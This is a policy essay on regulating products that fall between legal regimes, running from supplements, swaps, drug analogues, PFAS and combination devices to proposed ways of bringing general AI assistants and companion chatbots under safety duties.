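### When a supplement might be a medicine

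A rule of doubt decides which regime applies when a product seems to fit two. Since 2004, Article 2(2) of the EU's medicines directive, Directive 2001/83, has applied medicines law "in cases of doubt" when a product "may fall" within the definitions of both a medicine and another kind of product. The rule favours medicines law because that regime is stricter.

In *Hecht-Pharma v Bezirksregierung Lüneburg* (2009), the European Court of Justice had to consider how much doubt is enough. A German company sold capsules of fermented red rice as a food supplement. Each contained 1.33 mg of monacolin K, the same substance as lovastatin, a prescription drug for high cholesterol. The label recommended one to three capsules a day, or at most 4 mg, while patients on lovastatin take 10 to 80 mg.

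The local authority banned the capsules in December 2002 as an unauthorised medicine. A German appeal court accepted that nobody had proved they worked as a drug at the recommended dose, but it thought that under the rule of doubt it was enough that they might be a medicine.

The European Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the rule applies only when a product already meets the definition of a medicine and the doubt is about whether it is also something else. If doctors and patients don't know a product as a treatment and its maker doesn't present it as one, it counts as a medicine only when science has established that it can appreciably change how the body works at the intended dose.

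The judges worried about defining medicines too broadly, since medicines law is also meant to let goods move freely between countries. On the German court's reading, an authority could have banned almost any herbal capsule, because nobody can rule out every effect. But under the judgment, a company is better off if nobody studies its product. In 2018 the EU's food safety authority reported severe reactions to red rice supplements, including muscle damage, at intakes as low as 3 mg of monacolins a day, within the range on the Hecht-Pharma label. In 2022, twenty years after the original ban, the EU used food law to limit a daily portion to less than 3 mg of monacolins.

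The evidence requirement matters less when a company advertises a cure. García Vidal (2025), in *Borderline products and the precedence of medicinal product legislation*, explains that a product presented as treating disease is a medicine whether or not it works, and that hinting at treatment is enough if an average consumer would get that impression. In a September 2025 judgment about the company Kwizda Pharma, the court added that the rule of doubt is irrelevant when a product is clearly a medicine and clearly outside the other product category.

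A product that is a medicine must follow only medicines law. This stops companies from picking the regime they prefer, but it also disadvantages honest sellers. A company that registers its sage tea as a herbal medicine can't put the EU's organic logo on the packet, even if the leaves qualify and a rival sells the same leaves as food with the logo.

The EU is now replacing the directive. The final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026) drops both "cases of doubt" and "may fall." Medicines law will prevail when a product meets the definitions in both medicines law and another law, and the two laws conflict. This mostly codifies the Hecht-Pharma judgment, but the conflict condition is new and could let the second law apply alongside medicines law where the two are compatible.

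The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reported that the European Parliament gave the reform final approval in November. The European Medicines Agency expects the transition to last until 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The European Commission had also proposed a way to classify borderline products while companies are still developing them, according to Citeline's *EU Proposal Seeks To Address Borderline Product Classification ‘As Early As Possible’*. This might help companies more than a rule of doubt, because they would learn which trials they need before paying for the wrong ones.

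### Proving that a firm meant to evade

Unlike those two rules, an anti-evasion rule depends on why a product ended up outside its class. The Dodd-Frank Act brought credit default swaps under federal regulation after the AIG bailout. It also required the CFTC to write definitions that include deals and firms "structured to evade" the new rules, according to the rulemaking on Justia (2012).

The CFTC's definition treats a deal as a swap if somebody wilfully structured it to evade the swap rules. A separate provision, Rule 1.6, covers business moved abroad. Under the text in LegalFix's *§ 1.6*, a deal's form, label and paperwork don't settle whether it is evasive. Under the text in FindLaw's *§ 17.1.6 Anti-evasion*, the swap rules still apply to evasive foreign activity. That text also exempts deals structured as securities, so a firm that moves a product into the SEC's jurisdiction doesn't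 break Rule 1.6.

The agencies also anticipated the reverse of AIG's problem, in which sellers call a swap "insurance" to escape the swap rules. Mondaq's *Regulators issue final rules and interpretations further defining swap related terms* describes a safe harbour for real insurance, which requires the buyer to have something at stake throughout the contract. A contract labelled "insurance" that works as a swap gets no protection. Omitting the requirement to prove a loss once helped keep a swap outside New York's insurance law, but under the federal rules it tends to make the contract subject to swap regulation.

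Wilful evasion is hard to prove. In 2012 the CFTC said that acting solely for legitimate business purposes isn't wilful evasion, and that it expected firms to weigh regulatory costs when choosing between transactions. Most transaction structures have some commercial purpose, so a firm with careful lawyers and few emails revealing an intent to evade should be fairly safe from an evasion finding.

Demanding this proof makes sense because the definition of a swap is so broad that a firm could cross the line by accident. According to Sidley's *Investment Funds Update* (2026), the agencies admitted in 2012 that their definitions "could be read to include" contracts never before considered swaps, and lawyers have spent fourteen years working out what the agencies meant. In mid-2026 the agencies asked for public comments on the definitions. Baker Botts described this step as significant for its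 direction, since it didn't itself change any classification.

The CFTC seems to have waited more than a decade to charge anyone under Rule 1.6. In March 2023 it sued Binance, then the largest crypto exchange, citing internal messages and alleging that staff had coached valuable American customers to hide their location. Binance settled the whole case for $2.7 billion later that year, so no court had to decide how much proof of wilfulness is enough. The case shows that the rule can contribute to a large case when the documents are damning, but not how many firms the rule has deterred.

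### Near copies and anything that alters the mind

Drug law can avoid arguments about motive by asking how closely a new product resembles a banned one. In the early 1980s, underground chemists slightly altered drugs such as fentanyl to make molecules that weren't on the list of controlled substances. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. Prosecutors generally have to prove that a substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest classes, and either that it has a similar or greater effect on the nervous system or that the seller claimed or intended that it would. If the substance is intended for human consumption, the law then treats it like a drug in the strictest class.

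A test like this would probably catch 6-methylnicotine, if tobacco law had one.

But chemists have no agreed measure of the "substantial similarity" that the Federal Analogue Act requires. They can compare two molecules by their overall shape, by the groups attached to them or by how easily one can be turned into the other, and get different answers. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a drug called AET because the government's own scientists had disagreed about whether it was an analogue, so a defendant could hardly have known that it was illegal. Most other courts have upheld the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

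That protects people who make an honest mistake, but it makes the Act slow to use. Each prosecution needs expert witnesses, and one jury's verdict about a substance doesn't bind the next jury. Sellers of synthetic stimulants also printed "not for human consumption" on packets of supposed bath salts, much as peptide sellers print "research use only." In 2018 Congress made clear that such a label can't by itself defeat a prosecution.

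Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the drugs it covers by their effect, without comparing them to banned drugs. It prohibits producing or supplying any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A chemist can't get around the ban by changing the molecule, because a version that no longer affects the mind won't sell.

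This definition is wide enough to cover coffee, so Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Legal disputes then centred on what the exemptions covered. In 2017 two trials of people accused of supplying laughing gas collapsed because the gas is also an anaesthetic and so might be an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year. Before the Act passed, the government's drug advisers had also warned that it would be hard to prove a psychoactive effect in court without testing the substance on people.

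The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018. It found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling the drugs. Survey figures for England and Wales also fell:

| People who used a new psychoactive substance in the past year | 2015–16 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Aged 16 to 59 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

These falls are large, and their timing is consistent with an effect of the Act, but there was no comparison group, and a household survey misses most homeless people and prisoners, who were among the heaviest users of synthetic cannabis. The review found that street dealers had taken over much of the supply. Deaths involving these substances fell in England and Wales from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose in Scotland, mainly because of street tranquillisers. The Act seems to have worked well against shop sales and casual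 use, but much less well against dependence.

### Regulating the whole family

Under the Analogue Act, a trial determines which molecules are covered, whereas group regulation settles this in advance. In January 2023, five European countries proposed that the EU restrict PFAS as a family. Their definition covers almost any substance with a carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. It includes about 10,000 substances, many of which nobody has made yet, so a company couldn't avoid regulation by inventing a new PFAS, as the industry did when it replaced PFOA with GenX.

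This definition is precise enough for a chemist to apply from a drawing of the molecule, but it is too broad. The family includes stable plastics in heart valves as well as the chemicals that contaminated the Cape Fear River. The original proposal dealt with this through exemptions based on use. Most uses would end after 18 months, those without good substitutes would get another five or twelve years, and active ingredients in medicines and pesticides would be exempt.

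The PFAS proposal drew more than 5,600 comments. A revised version in August 2025 included the option of letting some industries, such as semiconductor makers, keep using PFAS under emission controls. The European Chemicals Agency's committees planned to finish their opinions by the end of 2026, after which the Commission must draft a restriction and member states must vote on it, so the proposal has no results yet. This slow progress is a drawback of covering 10,000 substances with one rule, which gives nearly every industry a reason to ask for an exemption.

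Fentanyl provides some evidence that group rules can work. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all variants of fentanyl that fit a structural definition. GAO later reported that law enforcement encounters with these variants fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. China, where many of the variants came from, banned the family too in May 2019, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the US ban. Deaths from ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, kept rising, and some dealers later turned to nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids. Congress made the US ban permanent in 2025.

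### One main effect, one lead office

Some products combine two regulated things, such as a stent (a mesh tube that holds an artery open) coated with a drug. Since 1990 American law has assigned these combination products to one part of the FDA according to their primary mode of action. The FDA defined this in 2005 as the action expected to contribute most to the product's overall therapeutic effect. The coated stent goes to the FDA's device centre because its main job is to hold the artery open, and the drug only helps keep the artery from narrowing again. The device centre can still require evidence about the drug.

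Some products have no single main effect. The FDA's example was a contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug for glaucoma. The agency looks for similar combination products and sends the new one to whichever centre handles them. If there are none, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the product's most important safety questions, which for this lens would be the drug centre.

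A company that is unsure how its product will be classified can ask the FDA for a ruling and recommend an answer. If the FDA doesn't reply within 60 days, the company's recommendation stands. This gives the regulator a reason to answer on time, which is unusual among the rules here.

The decision can still be worth a lot of money, so companies contest it. Prevor, a French company, wanted the FDA to treat its spray for washing chemical splashes off the skin as a device. The FDA classified it as mainly a drug because part of its effect came from a chemical reaction. A federal court rejected the agency's reasoning in 2012 and again in 2014, the second time because the FDA had expanded the drug category to cover products in which chemical action played only a minor part. There is good evidence that the system produces decisions quickly, but little on whether it makes patients safer. It also applies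 only to products with at least two regulated parts, so it can't bring a product under regulation if no existing regime covers it.

### Naming the firm

A regulator can also extend its rules to a single company by name. Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, partly because no agency had properly supervised AIG as a whole. The council can designate a financial company that isn't a bank if its distress, or its size and activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the Secretary's, and places the company under Federal Reserve supervision. A company can't avoid this by relabelling its products, because the decision applies to the whole firm.

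The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife, a life insurer, in 2014. GE Capital responded by selling businesses, cutting its assets by more than half and relying less on short-term borrowing. These changes made it less dangerous, and the council released it in June 2016. Goodhart and his coauthors had welcomed this kind of exit for hedge funds, though GE also had commercial reasons to leave finance.

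MetLife went to court instead. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation because the council hadn't assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, although its own guidance called for that, and hadn't considered what designation would cost the company. The statute doesn't define a threat to financial stability, so it's understandable that the judge wanted more careful reasoning. But the council had already taken about a year and a half to designate MetLife, and if it also has to estimate the chance that a healthy company will collapse, it may never designate one in time.

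The government dropped its appeal in 2018. By then the council had released AIG, and it released Prudential that October. It has designated no other company of this kind under presidents of either party. In 2012 the council also designated eight payment and clearing firms under a related power. They have kept that status, perhaps because few people dispute that the financial system depends on them.

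| Rule | Trigger | Benefit | Main weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual rule | No specific law covers the risk | Reaches products nobody foresaw | Usually acts after harm | Moderate: clear cases, few measured results |
| Rule of doubt | Product meets two definitions | Stops firms from choosing the lighter regime | Needs proof that the stricter definition applies | Weak: mostly court rulings |
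| Anti-evasion rule | Intent to avoid the regime | Makes labels and paperwork less useful | Intent is hard to prove | Weak: one large case, which settled |
| Similarity or effect test | Resemblance to a banned product, or effect on users | Catches redesigned products | Vague similarity, or a wide ban with disputed exemptions | Moderate for Britain's Act, weaker for the American one |
| Group regulation | Membership of a defined family | Stops substitution within the family | Includes harmless members, so exemptions multiply | Moderate for fentanyl, none yet for PFAS |
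| Assignment by main effect | The most important action | Gives a quick answer and one lead office | Can't reach products outside every regime | Good on speed, weak on safety |
| Designation | A regulator's finding about one firm | Reaches a dangerous firm whatever it sells | Slow, and open to legal and political challenge | Mixed: four companies, one court defeat |

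## Which cross-cutting rules could close the gaps for AI?

After people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people in early 2026, the EU acted faster than it had on red rice or PFAS. Its negotiators had agreed on a ban by May, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), and it took effect on December 2. The ban can apply to an AI system whose maker never intended the harm, so it could be a model for other AI rules.

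A ban like this is one of six approaches that might bring a general assistant under a safety duty when it answers questions about health, money, hiring, elections or loneliness. The other five are a presumption about marketing, a single supervisor, rules for whole companies, liability, and a new product class.

### Results the maker should have foreseen

The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. An app sold for "nudification" is easy to classify because its purpose is in the advertising. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system sold for something else is also illegal if:

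- its design, training or features make the banned material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- users can get that material without significant technical modification
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse

The maker of a general image generator therefore can't escape the rule by telling users not to undress people. An inspector can test the generator by entering the request several times. If the images keep appearing, the dispute is about whether the safeguards were adequate. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make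 it sufficiently unlikely.

The ban doesn't cover the assistant's answers on rashes or pensions, but lawmakers could reuse its structure. Under a similar rule for health, a company whose assistant foreseeably and repeatedly interprets symptoms would need adequate safeguards against dangerous advice, even if its terms of service say the assistant isn't for medical use.

The main objection is that a vague duty would make companies too cautious. Companies should refuse a request to undress a stranger, but medical advice is often useful, and a nervous company might refuse the question about meningitis too. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring tests instead of imposing a ban, and by listing specific bad results. The list for health might include telling someone with signs of meningitis to wait until morning, and the list for hiring might include scoring the same CV lower under a woman's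 name. Writing and defending a list for each field would be slow.

It is too early to know how well the ban works. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. This is a failure of enforcement, not classification, because these sites plainly fall within the ban. Nobody has yet tested how the ban applies to general systems, which is the harder part. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. It also describes requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about how they stop such apps from spreading. Pressure on app stores may work better than fining a site with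 no office in Europe.

### When a company sells an assistant for everything

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI offer a simpler approach, which is to presume that a company intends the regulated uses of its assistant if it markets the assistant for any task and excludes none. Lawmakers could extend this presumption to device law and financial advice. A company that invites people to "ask anything" would then have to meet the rules on diagnosis and investment advice or state clearly that it offers neither service.

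As with the AI Act, the main objection is that most companies would add the exclusion, and the man would get the same answer about his rash.

A regulator could accept a company's exclusion of a use only if the product follows it, for instance by declining to rank CVs. That would work fairly well for hiring, where a refusal means the man spends an hour or two reading the CVs himself. Refusing to discuss a fever could do much more harm, so the company should also be able to comply by showing that its medical answers are safe enough.

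The presumption also works only where there are already rules to apply. It could bring an assistant under device law, but many places have no rules for artificial companions, so presuming that a company intends companionship would achieve nothing there.

### One supervisor for the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act against companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. It has the same power over providers of AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions.

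Giving one agency an exclusive mandate helps when agencies would otherwise wait for each other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. That agency should then act whenever acting is less of a burden than being blamed for not acting. A national authority that suspects a breach can also ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act.

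But the AI Office enforces only one law. It can't apply medical device law when the assistant discusses a rash, or investment law when it picks a fund. The European Union also left several kinds of system to other authorities, including AI used in medical devices and other regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in courts, as well as some systems provided by financial institutions. If the man's bank supplied the chatbot, a financial supervisor might be responsible for it. The AI Office would supervise the assistant's maker but not the man's firm, so a national authority would have to handle his use of the assistant to choose a receptionist.

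These exceptions address the main objection to a single supervisor, that a body of AI specialists would know less about pensions than a financial regulator does. But they also bring back the boundaries that a single supervisor is meant to remove. Better information sharing would help. However, the preamble allows officials to use what they learn under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Lawmakers could drop that condition without moving any powers between agencies.

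A single supervisor also adds no duties. The AI Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it has few other rules that would help the daughter, so the AI Office would have little to enforce on her behalf.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies rather than to particular models or uses. For example, the rules could cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one.

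They argue that an AI developer resembles a bank more than a drug maker, because some of its risks don't come from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. But a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

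Entity-based rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report regularly on the dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against making dangerous abilities the trigger for the rules, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The Center for Data Innovation disagrees and wants a federal body to write and update a definition based on capabilities. The warning seems right where the developer does its own testing, but it is weaker if outsiders run the tests.

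A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending, for example by dividing $1.8 billion between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Neither subsidiary would reach the threshold alone, but banking law already has tests of common control that would count their spending together. A regulator would probably notice the attempt, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

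The more serious objection is that the rule would miss small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" and cites DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. It also warns that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds combined with other measures.

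A trigger based on AI spending largely addresses the worry about other industries, but not the problem raised by DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers behind the frontier, and write that for those risks "we do not have any very good answer." They still think the largest developers need their own rules, because new dangers will probably appear there first. As a possible intermediate step, they suggest that training one very large model would bring the whole company under the rules. California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

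Critics on the other side think existing rules require too little of the companies they cover. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, reports that three states have laws on frontier safety frameworks and that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. ARI objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics worry that the industry would capture this body.

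Entity-based rules would do little about the five questions, because the proposal targets dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their developers. The rules would not apply at all to a small company that sells the daughter an artificial friend built on somebody else's model.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

An injured person can sue under product liability law without anyone first classifying the assistant as a medical device. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use it. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively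 difficult to prove, the court can presume it if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. The father could have a claim if bad advice about his fever made him seriously ill, and so could his daughter if the chatbot caused her a psychiatric illness. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it wouldn't help if he chose a poor pension fund or if the assistant ranked an applicant unfairly. A wrong answer about an election wouldn't normally cause damage it covers either.

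Even the two possible claims are difficult to make, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its assistant's answers are information too. The patient could reply that the software that produced them is defective. That argument is more plausible for a chatbot than for a newspaper, since the same flaw can produce bad advice for thousands of people.

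An American court has made a similar distinction. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court decided the question.

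The usual objection to liability is that it applies only after the harm, and often not at all. Suppose a flaw costs each of 100 people €200,000, or €20 million in total, and fixing it would cost €5 million. If only ten of them sue and win, the company pays €2 million and saves money by leaving the flaw in place. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, add that product law presumes a manufacturer controls its product, which becomes less true as AI systems adapt. This argument is stronger for a household robot that learns from its owner than for an online assistant, which the company can change at any time.

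Liability is a useful backstop to testing before launch, though not a replacement for it. It can apply to products that no regulator has thought of, and it costs the maker of a harmless product very little.

### A new class for companions

California addressed the daughter's problem directly with a companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

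Because the law applies to what a system can do, a company can't escape it just by calling its product an assistant. The father's assistant is probably covered if it remembers earlier conversations. But the daughter uses her father's account, so the company may not know that she is fifteen, and the reminders might never appear. The procedure on suicide would still apply to her, since it covers users of any age.

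The law also excludes:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical help
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

These exclusions are sensible, because a bot that tracks parcels doesn't need a procedure for responding to despair. But people may come to use an excluded product differently. Ning and Ding point out that a customer-service chatbot could gradually become a companion, and that a cleaning robot could become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change. They suggest reassessing products after major updates, after a period such as twelve months, or when users report a change in their relationship with the product. Reassessment would catch more cases,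 but a company couldn't be sure at launch which rules would apply a year later.

A company could also remove its chatbot's memory to argue that the chatbot no longer sustains relationships. If users then became less attached, the law would not have failed, because the company would have reduced the risk, as a hedge fund does when it shrinks to avoid supervision. The law would have failed if users stayed just as attached by pasting in earlier conversations, since the company would have changed the design to fit the exclusion without reducing the risk.

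### The case for relying on existing law

Many people think AI needs few new rules because existing law already covers most of its uses. Wang and colleagues note that sector-specific frameworks govern many uses of general-purpose AI, and that each field has its own experts and legal tests. They also warn that firms get around rules aimed at one technology. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted a particular laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. Similarly, an employer could avoid an AI rule by replacing an AI ranking tool with an equally unfair spreadsheet.

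Overlapping duties can do harm as well. A serious fault in ChatGPT might fall under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law at once, and staff who write three reports about it have less time to fix it. The European Union accepted part of this argument in the preamble to its 2026 amendment, where it urges authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations.

Broad rules about how AI is used can also apply to many ordinary activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs. They argue that a business might have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. This reading is extreme, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised the business to comply.

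Existing law works best when it applies to conduct, as discrimination law does. An AI rule on hiring therefore mainly adds testing before harm occurs. The case for relying on existing law is weaker for health, because medical device law starts with the maker's stated purpose, and for pensions, because financial rules may not cover the company behind the assistant. It is weakest for the daughter's conversations, which belong to no established sector. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

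*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests a cautious way to find out where existing law falls short. Developers would have to report a narrow set of serious incidents, users could report others voluntarily, and the reports would go to agencies that already have authority in the relevant field. Those agencies could use their current powers first and ask for new ones when they found a gap. Incident reporting would cost much less than a new licensing system, but many companies may not report, and the agencies would not learn much until someone had been harmed.

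### How the options compare

| Option | Questions it could reach | Certainty for companies | Cost to low-risk products | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable results | All five, if lawmakers define the bad results | Low at first | Moderate, from tests and needless refusals | Hard, because inspectors can test outputs |
| Presumption from broad marketing | Health, money and hiring | Fairly high | Low | Easy, unless the product must follow its exclusions |
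| One supervisor | Only those with duties under the law it enforces | Moderate | Low, because it adds no duties | Moderate, since a firm might change supervisor but not its duties |
| Entity-based rules | Few directly | High | Very low | Hard, if a group's spending counts together |
| Liability | Health and companionship | Low until courts rule | Low | Hard to avoid by relabelling |
| New companion class | Companionship | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate, through the exclusions |

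Entity-based rules do well on all of the five questions except coverage, so they suit catastrophic risks but work poorly for AI advice about rashes or pensions. The presumption costs little and is fairly clear, but it needs a test of what the product does, or companies will rebut it by adding a sentence to their terms of service.

For health and companionship, a duty based on foreseeable results, combined with liability for the harm it fails to prevent, probably offers the most protection. That duty would also be the hardest of the six rules to write. Lawmakers could start with a few results that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as encouraging a suicidal teenager to act, and add others as incident reports come in. Hiring needs less new law, though an applicant who suspects discrimination usually lacks evidence of how the assistant ranked the CVs.
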